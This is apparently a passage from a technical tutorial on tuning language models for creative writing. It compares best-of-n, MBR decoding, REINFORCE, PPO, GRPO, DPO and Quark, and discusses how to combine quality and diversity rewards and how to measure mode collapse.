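Selection changes which texts users see, and the KL divergence can measure this change just as it does for a tuned model. Give each possible text a position u, the share of the model's samples that score lower. Selecting the best of n multiplies the probability of a text at position u by n · uⁿ⁻¹, because any of the n samples can be the winner and the other n − 1 must all score lower. For n = 16, a text at the very top becomes 16 times as likely, and one in the middle becomes about 2,000 times less likely. The KL divergence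 is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected texts:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The result is in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

| Samples | Selected text beats a fresh one | KL divergence (at most) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.64 |
| 16 | 94% | 1.84 |
| 64 | 98% | 3.17 |
| 256 | 99.6% | 4.55 |

Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula, which researchers had often treated as exact, is an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two possible outputs, each with a probability of 50%. Selection can at most double the probability of the better output, so the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69. The formula gives 1.84 at n = 16 and keeps growing as n increases. For long texts, the formula is nearly exact. If no text has a probability above one in a million, the error at n = 16 is below 0.0005.

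The returns diminish quickly. Going from 16 samples to 256 takes 16 times as much computation and raises the win rate by less than 6 points. A win here only means a higher reward, and readers may not notice the difference. Still, Beirami and colleagues cite experiments in which best-of-n reached higher win rates than reinforcement learning with a KL penalty at the same distance from the base model. They also discuss a variant that selects after every block of text instead of at the end. This variant generally reaches similar results with a tenth of the samples, but it needs a score that works on unfinished texts.

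### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

Best-of-n needs a metric that can score a text on its own, but similarity metrics such as BLEU or COMET need a reference, which nobody has for a new request. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding instead uses the model's own samples as references for each other. It compares every sample with every other and returns the one with the highest average similarity. The idea is that whatever most samples agree on is probably right.

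This makes sense for translation, where good outputs should resemble each other, but much less for stories. In the earlier example of a city that loses its water supply, texts A and B described nearly the same drought, while C described an attack. Their average similarities to the other two texts are 0.60, 0.55 and 0.25, so MBR returns A. Distinctiveness was one minus this average, so MBR always picks the least distinctive text.

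MBR also takes a lot of computation, since the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of samples. In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) sampled 128 translations of each passage from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, which requires about 16,000 comparisons per passage. One faster version first cuts the 128 candidates to 32 using a metric that needs no reference, then compares only those, which requires about 1,000 comparisons.

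The three researchers wanted to know whether the selected translations were really better. Selecting with MetricX, a trained metric that predicts how many error points a translation deserves, gave an average MetricX score of 0.66, compared with 1.58 for greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token. A gain on the metric used for selection is weak evidence that the translations are better, so earlier work had evaluated the results with a different metric. The score on XCOMET-XXL, another trained metric, rose from 82.3 to 85.5, so the method worked by that standard.

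Human raters disagreed with the metrics. They marked errors in 400 passages for each of six language pairs, using the error scheme described earlier for professional translators. They generally rated translations selected with any single metric no better than those from greedy decoding, and sometimes significantly worse. For one metric, raters judged the selected translations worse than the greedy ones even though six other trained metrics scored them higher. Kovacs and colleagues call this metric bias. These metrics are trained on similar data and miss some of the same errors, so a second trained metric is a weak check on the first.

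In one of their examples, a buyer in a Chinese text phones to ask whether an order has shipped, and the seller says not yet, it can go out in the afternoon. MetricX and XCOMET-XXL both selected a fluent translation in which the seller doesn't have the item in stock. A metric that compares a candidate only with other candidates doesn't use the source, so a mistake that many samples share can raise a candidate's score. The researchers suggest that older studies found real gains because translation systems used to write awkwardly and selection made their output more fluent. Current models are already fluent, so only the loss of accuracy remains.

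Selecting with many metrics at once worked better. A program ranked the 128 samples on each metric and returned the one with the best average rank. Raters found samples selected with a mix of trained and word-overlap metrics significantly better than greedy decoding outputs. However, only one person rated each passage, although the same person rated all versions of it.

### Revising drafts against a score

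Best-of-n and MBR can only return texts that the model would have written anyway. A model that sees its earlier drafts and their scores can build on them. *Reward Is Enough* (2025) tested this on 100 creative-writing tasks, each built around four randomly chosen sentences. GPT-4.1 wrote and scored 50 drafts per task, one after another, with its earlier attempts in view. An automatic judge preferred the last draft to the best of 50 independent samples 93.8% of the time, after a correction for length. The method was preferred much less often (59.5%) against Reflexion, an older method in which the model writes itself notes about what went wrong.

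The result against best-of-50 is so lopsided that GPT-4.1's scores may have been a poor guide to its best samples. The win rates also come from a model's judgements. The paper notes that this kind of automatic comparison correlates with human judgements at up to 0.98, but that figure comes from ranking whole chatbots, which is easier than comparing two texts. Revision is also slower than best-of-n, because the drafts must be written one after another and the prompt keeps getting longer.

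*R2-Write* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a shorter loop with separate models for writing and judging. The judge scores a draft against a rubric and comments on it. The writer turns the comments into a passage of reflection, as if it had noticed the problems itself, and then rewrites the draft. A program keeps the revision only if its score goes up, and stops the loop after at most three rounds. The researchers use this loop to produce training examples, not to write for users.

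### Training on the best samples

The simplest training method, rejection-sampling fine-tuning, makes the effect of selection permanent. The model writes n texts per prompt, a program keeps the best, and ordinary next-word training on the kept texts makes the model more likely to write such texts on the first try. Meta used this method for Llama 2 in 2023. The only feedback required is which sample is best, so an expert could choose instead of a program. Apart from the sampling, the method takes no more compute than other training on example texts.

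If the model learned perfectly, one round with 16 samples would teach it to produce outputs like the best of 16 from the original model. A second round would select the best of 16 from those, which amounts to the best of 256 from the original model. Repeated rounds can therefore optimize the score much more than selection alone could at a practical n, and the KL bound grows too, from 1.84 nats after the first round to 4.55 after the second.

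One weakness of this method is that it trains the model only on the selected outputs. If nearly all outputs, good and bad, open with the same cliché, the selected ones will too, and training on them won't make the cliché rarer. The method also treats all selected outputs the same, whether they are brilliant or barely adequate.

### REINFORCE

REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, uses the rewards themselves. After each batch of samples, it changes the weights in the direction

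average over the sampled texts of (r − b) · ∇ log π(y | x)

where ∇ log π(y | x) is the change in the weights that raises the log probability of text y fastest, r is the text's reward, and b is a baseline, such as the average reward. If the rewards are 1 for the best sample and 0 for the others, and b is 0, this is the same as training on the best samples.

Suppose four texts have rewards of 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8. Without a baseline, the update pushes up the probability of all four, including the worst. With a baseline of 0.5, it pushes the last text up and the first one down, and has no effect on the other two. Because all probabilities must add up to one, equal pushes on every text cancel out, so the baseline doesn't change the direction of the update on average. It only reduces noise. Yang and colleagues describe the update without a baseline as unbiased but with high variance.

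REINFORCE needs only a score for each text, not the score's gradient, so researchers could use it with BLEU, which is not differentiable. It needs fresh samples throughout training because the average is over texts generated by the current policy. Researchers usually include the KL penalty by subtracting β · log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) from each text's reward.

RBC Borealis' *Tutorial #7*, from the Royal Bank of Canada's AI research institute, explains why nobody trains a text generator from scratch on rewards. A network with random weights would almost never write a sentence that receives any reward, so it would have nothing to learn from. The tutorial also reports that gains over next-word training were small in early work, even for models that could already write, and that researchers often needed tricks to make the method work at all.

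### PPO and GRPO

One unlucky batch can push a policy so far that it writes nonsense, and then all its new samples are nonsense too. PPO (proximal policy optimisation, 2017) limits how far each step can go. For each token, it compares the probability under the updated policy with the probability when the model wrote the text. If ρ is the ratio of the two and A the advantage, meaning how much better than expected the token turned out, PPO maximises the average of

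min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where clip keeps ρ within the given limits. With ε = 0.2, a token with a positive advantage that had a probability of 10% gains nothing more once it reaches 12%. For a negative advantage, the incentive ends at 8%. This makes it safer to use each batch for several updates, which matters because writing the samples takes much of the time.

PPO usually gets its advantages from a value model, a second network that reads an unfinished text and predicts its final reward. If the prediction rises from 0.5 to 0.6 over a sentence, the tokens in that sentence get some credit. But this network has to be trained alongside the policy and often has about as many weights as the policy does. It is also hard to predict a judge's rating of a whole story from its first page.

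GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) does without the value model. The policy writes a group of texts for the same prompt, and the group provides the baseline:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

For rewards of 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.21, so the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Every token in a text gets that text's advantage. GRPO saves the memory that a large value model would use, but it needs several texts per prompt. Yang and colleagues find that methods without a value model now dominate research on language models.

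Dividing by the standard deviation is a drawback for writing because GRPO then gives a small difference in reward, which may be pure noise, as much weight as a large one. Rewards of 0.49, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51 give exactly the same advantages as before. For the edit-trained reward model described earlier, such small gaps were weak evidence of writers' preferences. Yes-or-no rewards have the opposite problem. If 95% of a model's texts pass, all eight texts in a group pass about two thirds of the time, and the model learns nothing from that group because every advantage is zero.

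### DPO

DPO (direct preference optimisation, 2023) learns directly from pairs in which someone preferred one text to the other. It has no separate reward model, and it follows from two formulas given earlier. Solving the formula for the best policy under the KL penalty for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log( π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + β · log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two texts for the same prompt. Z(x), which no one can compute, is the same for both and cancels out. Putting what remains into the Bradley–Terry loss gives

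loss = −log sigmoid( β · [ log( π(chosen | x)/π₀(chosen | x) ) − log( π(rejected | x)/π₀(rejected | x) ) ] )

At the start of training, the policy equals the base model, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training raises the log probability of the chosen text by 2 and lowers that of the rejected text by 3, the difference is 5, the sigmoid's input is 0.5, and the loss falls to 0.47.

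DPO needs no new samples during training, so it takes little more compute than imitating examples. Engineers can train directly on experts' choices or, if they have only a score, make pairs from high- and low-scoring samples. The loss depends only on the difference between the changes in the two texts' log probabilities. If the chosen text's log probability falls by 5 and the rejected one's by 10, the loss is also 0.47, although the model has become less likely to write either. The lost probability goes to other texts, which may be worse than both, and their quality goes unchecked because DPO never samples them. Engineers can reduce this problem by collecting new pairs from the tuned model and training again.

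### Quark

Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, avoid both the value model and the noisy updates by telling the model how good each training text is. Their method repeats three steps:

1. The model writes texts, and a program scores them and adds them to a pool.
2. The program sorts the pool by reward and divides it into equal parts, for example five. Each part has its own special token.
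3. The model trains on all the texts with next-word prediction and a KL penalty, with the matching token in front of the prompt.

To get good texts, the engineer puts the token for the top part in front of the prompt, both when collecting new samples and when using the trained model. Bad samples are useful because the model learns to connect them with the lower tokens. The method uses only the order of the rewards, so an outlier can't distort the training, but it loses information about how much better one text is than another.

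The researchers tested Quark on GPT-2 with prompts that tend to provoke toxic text. The share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations was toxic fell from 52.0% to 3.5%, compared with 4.4% for PPO. Perplexity, measured by a larger model, rose from 11.3 to 12.5 with Quark and to 14.3 with PPO, so Quark reduced fluency less. The paper states that people also rated Quark's texts less toxic than those of every baseline, but its table shows a tie with PPO on the main test, at 12% each. People found Quark's texts more fluent than PPO's (28% to 18%, with the rest undecided).

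It was less successful against repetition when used on its own. Rewarding varied word sequences reduced the share of repeated word pairs from 69% to 40%, while the older method of directly lowering the probability of repeated tokens reduced it to 24%.

The methods differ as follows in what they need, leaving aside the model or people who give the scores.

| Method | Feedback | New samples during training | Other networks needed |
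|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | The best of several texts | Once per round | None |
| REINFORCE | A number per text | Constantly | Base model |
| PPO | A number per text | Constantly | Base model and value model |
| GRPO | A number for each text in a group | Constantly | Base model |
| DPO | Pairs with a preferred text | None | Base model |
| Quark | An order from worst to best | Once per round | Base model |

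### One score for a long text

All of these methods can learn from a single judgement of a whole text, but this makes learning slow when texts are long. *Beyond Sparse Rewards* (Cao, Shu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that should write positive film reviews. It writes "The movie boasts breathtaking visuals, but the story falls flat" and gets a reward of −2. Because this reward applies to the whole sentence, training discourages "breathtaking visuals" as much as "falls flat". The model can learn which phrase lowered the reward only by writing many other reviews in which the two occur separately.

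The longer a text is, the harder it is to learn from a single score which sentences were good. Suppose a story has 40 sentences, each of which independently raises or lowers the score by a similar amount. Each sentence then accounts for only 2.5% of the variation in scores, and the rest is noise when judging that sentence. The model needs roughly 40 times as many samples to learn whether the sentence was a good idea as it would if someone scored the sentence separately.

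Cao and colleagues therefore ask a second model to mark the phrases responsible for the score. In the example, each token in "breathtaking visuals" gets +1 and each in "story falls flat" gets −1, and PPO optimizes a weighted sum of these rewards and the overall reward. They tested this on GPT-2 with prompts from negative texts, using a weight of 0.2 for the extra rewards. GPT-2 continued 43% of the prompts positively after plain PPO and 59% after PPO with the extra rewards. It also needed fewer samples to learn with the extra rewards.

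Positive and negative words are easy to identify, though. In a story, a clue on the first page may look like a pointless detail until the last page, and a judge who scores sentences one by one would give it a low score. Many faults, such as a slow middle, don't belong to any one sentence. Scores for parts of a text can speed up learning, but they also replace the quality of the whole with something easier to measure.

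### Training methods compared

Liu and colleagues compared several kinds of training on one small model, Qwen3-8B, which writes out its reasoning before the final text. They used 3,000 examples for imitation and 5,000 prompts for PPO, with DeepSeek-V3.1 as the judge. The first score is for WritingBench, the test of mostly practical writing described in the last section, and the second is for the quality of research reports.

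| Training | WritingBench | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8 | 5.98 |
| PPO | 78.4 | 6.86 |
| Imitation of a larger model | 78.8 | 6.60 |
| Imitation of a larger model, then PPO | 80.2 | 7.25 |
| Imitation of revised drafts, final texts only | 76.7 | 6.60 |
| Imitation of revised drafts with reflections | 80.7 | 7.19 |
| The same, then PPO | 82.2 | 7.46 |
| The same, then PPO with a reward for reflections | 83.8 | 7.80 |

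On WritingBench, imitating a larger model works as well as PPO and takes much less computing: the imitation stage took 40 GPU-hours (hours of work for one graphics processor), and reinforcement learning took 580. But imitation requires a model that writes better than the one being trained. The larger model scored 79.1 and the small one had already reached 78.8, so more imitation of the same model could hardly have helped, while PPO raised the score further.

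The reward for reflections in the last row is an attempt to score parts of the output. For each passage where the model criticises its draft, the judge checks whether the problem is real, whether the proposed fix agrees with the rubric, and whether the fix appears in the final text. A passage gets +1 if all three hold and −1 otherwise. These scores count only if the final text at least ties with a good reference text, so the model isn't rewarded for good reflections when its answer is bad. Using these scores improved the results and shortened the reasoning by about 20%.

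Liu and colleagues also varied the algorithm and the form of the reward, starting from the untrained model:

| Reward | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| The judge rates the text on its own | 73.4 | 75.2 |
| The judge compares the text with a good reference | 78.4 | 77.9 |

They conclude that PPO consistently beats GRPO, but in their figures GRPO is ahead when the judge rates each text on its own. The form of the reward made a bigger difference than the algorithm. This fits the earlier finding that a judge provides a better reward with a reference answer than without one.

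Models assign all the benchmark scores. In a check of 100 cases, three human experts agreed with the models' rubric scores about 90% of the time. But the experts could see the scores and the reasons for them, which makes agreement more likely than if they had graded the texts themselves.

Training a model to write better can also harm its other abilities, while selecting among its outputs does not. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, PPO lowered scores on a mathematics test by one to three points. *RLMR* (2025) reports larger losses from training on a writing reward model alone. The writing score rose from 6.14 to 6.35, but accuracy fell from 83.4% to 80.4% on IFEval, a test of whether a model follows precise instructions, and from 74.8% to 68.4% on the harder ComplexBench.

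### Prompting, imitation and reinforcement learning on one task

In *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models*, Wei, Lu and colleagues (2025) compared the approaches on a narrower task and had human experts rate the results. The task was to write Chinese greetings for major holidays such as the Spring Festival or other occasions such as a new car. The researchers, most of them at Baidu, wanted a model with 7 billion parameters to do this well because larger models are slow and expensive to run for many users.

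The policy was trained with GRPO on one of two rewards. The first is a reward model trained on about 6,300 pairs of greetings labelled by language models. One model wrote the case for a greeting, another wrote the case against it, a third chose the label, and a fourth checked it. The second is a judge that is given written principles and outputs only "good" or "bad". To improve the judge's instructions, one model wrote bad greetings that were hard to recognise, and another analysed the judge's mistakes. The table gives the percentage of greetings that the experts rated excellent.

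| Model | Holidays | Other occasions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 50.0 | 50.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3, prompted | 93.0 | 85.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 57.6 | 53.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, imitation | 90.0 | 86.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, imitation, then GRPO on the reward model | 94.6 | 91.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO on the judge | 95.0 | 92.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, imitation, then GRPO on the judge | 93.0 | 90.2 |

Imitation alone gives a 32-point improvement on both kinds of greeting, and reinforcement learning adds about five or six more. The prompted models received only a plain request, so a carefully revised prompt might close part of the gap. For holiday greetings, prompting the much larger DeepSeek-V3 works nearly as well as any training, so the main argument for tuning there is that the larger model costs more to run.

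The three versions with reinforcement learning differ too little to rank. All the percentages are multiples of 0.2, which suggests 500 greetings per figure, and at that sample size a two-point gap could easily be chance. More importantly, GRPO on the reward model converged only after imitation, while GRPO on the judge worked without it.

It therefore isn't clear that imitation has to come first. It helped in R2-Write but made no clear difference for greetings with the judge. *Writing-Zero* (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning straight after general pre-training and found results comparable to those from the usual two stages. Imitation probably matters most when the model is so weak at the start, or the reward so unreliable, that early samples give little guidance.

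### When selection is enough

The greetings are also a case where selection could replace training. The untuned model wrote an excellent holiday greeting 58% of the time. If samples for the same request vary independently, at least one of four will be excellent 97% of the time. Best-of-4 would then do as well as the researchers did with GRPO, provided someone could always recognise an excellent greeting.

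In a test set, the judge accepted 98% of the popular greetings but also 27% of the unpopular ones. If it made errors at the same rates on the model's greetings, about 83% of those it accepted would be excellent. Drawing more samples wouldn't raise that share, because a yes-or-no judge can't rank the greetings it accepts. Training can raise it by applying the same judge repeatedly. If the model learned to write greetings like the accepted ones, and the judge then filtered its new greetings, the share would rise to about 95%. This calculation assumes that the judge's errors are random. If the judge always accepts a certain kind of bad greeting, repeated filtering makes that kind more common.

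So selection is enough when the base model writes what is wanted fairly often, the reward can be used to identify those texts, and the extra sampling doesn't take too much compute. If a text takes 10 seconds of GPU time, best-of-16 uses an extra 150 seconds per request, and after about 14,000 requests this exceeds the 580 GPU-hours that reinforcement learning took in R2-Write. A tool for drafting a few hundred reports a year would take decades to reach that many requests, while a popular chatbot would reach it within minutes. If good texts are very rare among the samples, the engineer needs revision or training however much compute is available.

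Selection is also an easy way to test a reward before training on it. An engineer can generate 16 texts for each of a few hundred prompts, select the best by the reward, and ask readers to compare them with ordinary samples, without telling them which is which. If readers don't prefer the selected texts, as happened with single metrics in Kovacs and colleagues' translations, training on that reward is unlikely to produce texts they prefer.

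## Combining scores without losing variety

Selection and training both need a single number for each text, so an engineer who wants text that is both coherent and distinctive has to combine two scores. In the earlier example of a city that loses its water supply, text A was the most coherent, C was the most distinctive, and B came second on both. Four common rules produce three different winners:

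| Text | Equal weights | Product | 0.3 coherence + 0.7 distinctiveness | Distinctiveness, if coherence is at least 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **0.600** | **0.320** | 0.520 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.575 | 0.315 | 0.525 | **0.45** |
| C | 0.550 | 0.263 | **0.630** | fails |

In a weighted sum, A wins if the weight on coherence is above 0.44, and C wins if it is below. B doesn't win at any weight, so an engineer who considers B the best compromise can't select it by adjusting the weights and needs a different kind of rule.

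### Putting the scores on one scale

Weights are only meaningful if the scores have similar ranges. If coherence ran from 0 to 100, A would get a sum of 80.4 and C 35.75, and distinctiveness would hardly matter. Engineers therefore often normalise each score before adding, by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. With equal weights, the three texts then score 0.04 (A), −0.05 (B) and 0.01 (C). A still ranks first, but C moves from last to second. Normalising gave distinctiveness more influence because its scores were closer together than the coherence scores.

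In *Two is better than one*, Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) combine two rewards for mathematics problems. One lies between 0 and 1, while the other measures the model's confidence on a different scale. When they added the rewards before normalising, the confidence reward had roughly ten times as much effect on the updates as the other, and accuracy suffered. They now normalise each reward separately within the group of samples for a prompt.

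Normalising each score separately has the same drawback as GRPO's normalisation. If all the texts in a group are about equally coherent, tiny differences in coherence count as much as large differences in distinctiveness.

### What the policy can neglect

Under a weighted sum, a gain on one score can offset a loss on the other, so the policy can raise its total without improving the harder quality. Suppose a text of random words joins the batch, with a distinctiveness of 0.95 and a coherence of 0.10. With weights of 0.7 on distinctiveness and 0.3 on coherence, it scores 0.695 and beats C, which rises to 0.677 because the new text increases C's distinctiveness score. Under the product rule, the random words score 0.095 and come last.

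Multiplying the scores rewards proportional improvement. Raising distinctiveness from 0.40 to 0.45 increases the product as much as raising coherence from 0.80 to 0.90. The policy therefore gains less from a given increase in a score that is already high. The scores must also be positive. A reward model's output can be negative, and multiplying a negative reward by a higher distinctiveness score lowers the product.

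A threshold gives no extra reward for raising coherence from 0.6 to 0.9, so a tuned policy may write many texts that barely pass. Small errors in the coherence score then determine which texts count. But a threshold suits a quality that readers want enough of rather than as much as possible, such as similarity between neighbouring sentences. The best texts don't have the highest similarity scores.

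### Why an accurate reward still narrows the output

None of these rules guarantees that the model will keep writing different texts for the same prompt. Tuning can reduce variety even if the reward matches readers' preferences perfectly.

Suppose the base model writes two outputs equally often, but the first is slightly better, so its reward is 0.2 higher. Tuning with the KL-regularised objective multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by exp(0.2/β). With β = 0.05, this is e⁴, so the first output becomes about 55 times as likely as the second. If these were the only two outputs, two samples would differ 50% of the time before tuning but only 3.5% of the time afterwards. With β = 0.2, they would still differ 39% of the time. The objective contains no term for variety as such, even though a reader might not mind getting the second output.

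If the two rewards are exactly equal, the ratio does not change, but real rewards are rarely equal, even for equally good texts. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended prompts. Scores from reward models and judges matched the average ratings less closely when the answers were of similar quality. Some drop is expected, because any imperfect score is less reliable for small differences. But tuning acts on any difference in reward, so a gap of 0.2 turns into a ratio of 55 to 1 even when it is arbitrary.

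### Raters who prefer the familiar

Errors in the reward would matter less for variety if they were random. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that they aren't, because people tend to prefer text that is familiar and easy to process. They model the reward as

r(x, y) = quality(x, y) + α · log π₀(y | x)

where α measures how much raters favour text that the base model considers likely. Putting this into the solution for the tuned policy gives

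π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(quality(x, y)/β)

where ∝ means "proportional to". If α is zero, the exponent is 1. If α equals β, it is 2, and tuning squares the base model's probabilities before rescaling them. Suppose there are three equally good plots that the base model uses 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. After tuning, the shares are 78%, 20% and 2%. The raters' taste for the familiar acts as a tie-breaker, which matters most when many answers are equally good, as in fiction.

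To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from a public dataset. Each pair contained two answers to the same prompt that raters had scored equally for correctness. The more probable answers still tended to get higher ratings for overall helpfulness. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another.

This is good evidence that probable text gets higher ratings, but equally correct answers can differ in quality. A probable answer may also be clearer, in which case the raters were right to prefer it. The estimates use the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole text, so one can't put 0.57 into the formula to predict how much variety tuning will remove.

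Replacing raters with a judge model may not solve the problem. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites research in which judge models preferred text they could easily predict, whoever had written it. The paper itself finds that post-training, the tuning that follows general pre-training, makes a model's writing more predictable but barely changes which text it prefers as a judge.

### When the variety disappears

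The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) cites 2023 work by Kirk and colleagues for the claim that tuning towards preferred answers concentrates probability on a narrow set of them and reduces creativity. Researchers often call this mode collapse.

Later findings differ on which stage of training reduces variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes results by Liu in which training models to imitate example answers preserved variety and DPO reduced it. After tuning, 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, got answers that all had the same meaning.

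Zhang and colleagues found that both imitation and DPO reduced variety when they asked successive versions of Tulu 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, to continue poems. Diversity, measured as one minus the average similarity between outputs, was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after imitation and 10.8% after DPO. Some of the first drop may be harmless, since a base model doesn't reliably follow instructions and some of its variety probably comes from straying from the task. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), imitation can leave a model either less or more varied than the texts it learns from, depending on the model and the data.

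### How similar is too similar?

The best-known measurements are in *Artificial Hivemind*, for which Jiang and colleagues gave 25 models the same 100 open-ended prompts and sampled 50 answers per prompt from each. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a prompt was above 0.8. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models produced the same motto, word for word, for a social media page about success and wealth.

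For comparison, answers to unrelated prompts had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that this baseline is too low, because two answers to one prompt share a topic and a format even when their ideas differ. They compared pairs of the original answers that responded to the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity was still 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8.

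The original answers exceeded 0.8 about two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas, so there is still a real effect, but it is smaller than the first comparison suggests. The similarities of 0.2 and 0.3 in the water-supply example would be unusually low for real embeddings. If different ideas typically have a similarity of about 0.7, their distinctiveness measured by embedding distance is only about 0.3, and adding this to a coherence score without normalising will give it little influence on the reward.

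Counting ideas directly avoids this problem. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model read 750 metaphors for time from 15 newer models and record what each compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them, and in 90.2% of the answers from the original study. But time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, and people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Nobody knows how often people would choose a river given the same prompt, because neither team has a human comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowdworkers but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

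### Scoring a set of outputs

A reward for variety has to compare the policy's outputs with each other. Suppose an engineer instead measures distinctiveness against a fixed collection that contains only texts A and B, and text C scores 0.75. A policy that writes only C then gets 0.75 every time, although its outputs have no variety. If the engineer compares eight copies of C with each other, every similarity is 1 and each copy gets zero.

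GRPO already samples a group of answers for each prompt, which makes such comparisons easy. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses these groups in a method called DARLING. A classifier trained on human labels predicts whether two answers have essentially the same meaning. An answer's diversity is the share of the other answers that differ from it, and its reward is its quality times its diversity. If two of four jokes about programming use the same pun on "bug", each of them gets a diversity of 2/3 and the other two get 1.

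Suppose seven of eight answers share one idea, the eighth has another, and all have a quality of 0.8. Each of the seven gets 0.8 × 1/7 = 0.11, and the eighth gets 0.8. Training makes the rare idea more common, which lowers its diversity score. If there are only two ideas, with qualities of 0.9 and 0.6, and we ignore the KL penalty, training settles at roughly 60% for the better idea and 40% for the other. At that point, 0.9 × 0.4 equals 0.6 × 0.6, so neither idea has an advantage. Without the penalty, a reward for quality alone would move all the probability to the better idea.

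### Training for quality and variety

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) applies the threshold rule to DPO in a method called DivPO. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and a program splits them by reward into a good group and a bad one. DivPO uses the most diverse answer in the good group as the preferred text and the least diverse answer in the bad group as the rejected one, then trains the model as in ordinary DPO. The stated aim is to give all high-reward answers similar probabilities.

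*DIVE* (2025) also filters before choosing for diversity, because its researchers suspected that the most diverse answers would often be poor outliers. However, it identifies outliers by their distance from other answers, so it may also discard good answers that are unusual.

Li and colleagues compared DARLING with DivPO and GRPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 10,000 prompts from real chatbot users. The table shows the length-corrected win rate from a benchmark on which GPT-4o compares answers with those of a reference model. The last column is the average number of answers per prompt that differ in meaning.

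| Training | Win rate | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9% | 5.28 |
| DivPO | 43.5% | 4.34 |
| GRPO on quality | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| GRPO on quality, without dividing by the standard deviation | 52.6% | 2.28 |
| GRPO on quality × diversity | 51.6% | 3.35 |
| The same, without dividing by the standard deviation (DARLING) | 55.2% | 5.49 |
| Normalised quality + normalised diversity | 53.2% | 5.23 |
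| Quality × share of new four-word sequences | 53.8% | 3.59 |

Tuning on quality alone removed more than half of the distinct answers. DivPO kept most of them but improved quality less, and DARLING did best on both quality and variety. However, dividing by the standard deviation amplifies noise in the reward, and removing that step accounts for more than half of DARLING's lead in quality over ordinary GRPO. Removing it barely affects variety on its own, but makes the diversity reward work much better.

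Multiplying the scores worked about as well as adding them once both were on the same scale. On a separate set of creative-writing prompts, the sum reached 69.2% and the product 68.8%, a difference well within the margin of error. The definition of "different" mattered more. Rewarding four-word sequences that appear in no other answer gave similar quality but far fewer distinct answers, because a model can express the same idea in new words.

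The figures for distinct answers probably make DARLING look better than it is. Li and colleagues trained their classifier on the same human labels as the benchmark's classifier, so the model was trained on a measure similar to the one used to test it. The added variety can also come with unwanted explanation. In one of their examples, a user asks for one shop to try first for a leather wallet, without the reasoning. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model answers "Amazon" all four times. After DARLING, it suggests Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, but adds a long explanation each time.

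### Possibility numbers

In *Improving Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models with Possibility Exploration Fine-Tuning*, Mai and Carson-Berndsen (2024) had earlier tried to get variety without a reward. GPT-4o wrote four different replies to each of 1,000 conversations. A program gave each reply a random "possibility number" from 1 to 9 and put that number in the prompt. Training made each reply more likely given its own number and less likely given the other three replies' numbers. To get five different replies, a program samples five numbers.

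For Mistral 7B, a small open model, they report these results:

| Method | Diversity | Incoherent replies |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned, temperature 1.5 | 0.383 | 3.6% |
| Untuned, asked for a list of replies | 0.58 | 7.9% |
| Imitation, one reply per conversation | 0.495 | 2.6% |
| Imitation, four replies per conversation | 0.522 | 3.1% |
| Possibility numbers | 0.585 | 3.9% |

Over half of the gain came from ordinary imitation of GPT-4o's replies, so the possibility numbers account for only part of it. The untuned model's result also shows that raising the temperature has limits. A higher temperature changes the wording more readily than the idea and can produce nonsense.

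Mai and Carson-Berndsen noticed that models acting as coherence judges gave high scores to conservative replies and lower scores to unconventional ones that were still coherent. In a weighted sum, such a judge would penalise originality, and the engineer would have to put extra weight on distinctiveness to compensate. Mai and Carson-Berndsen instead counted a reply as incoherent only if two different judges both gave it less than 6 out of 10. The judges' bias is another argument for a threshold, since underrating an unconventional but coherent reply does no harm as long as the reply passes.

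### Asking for several answers

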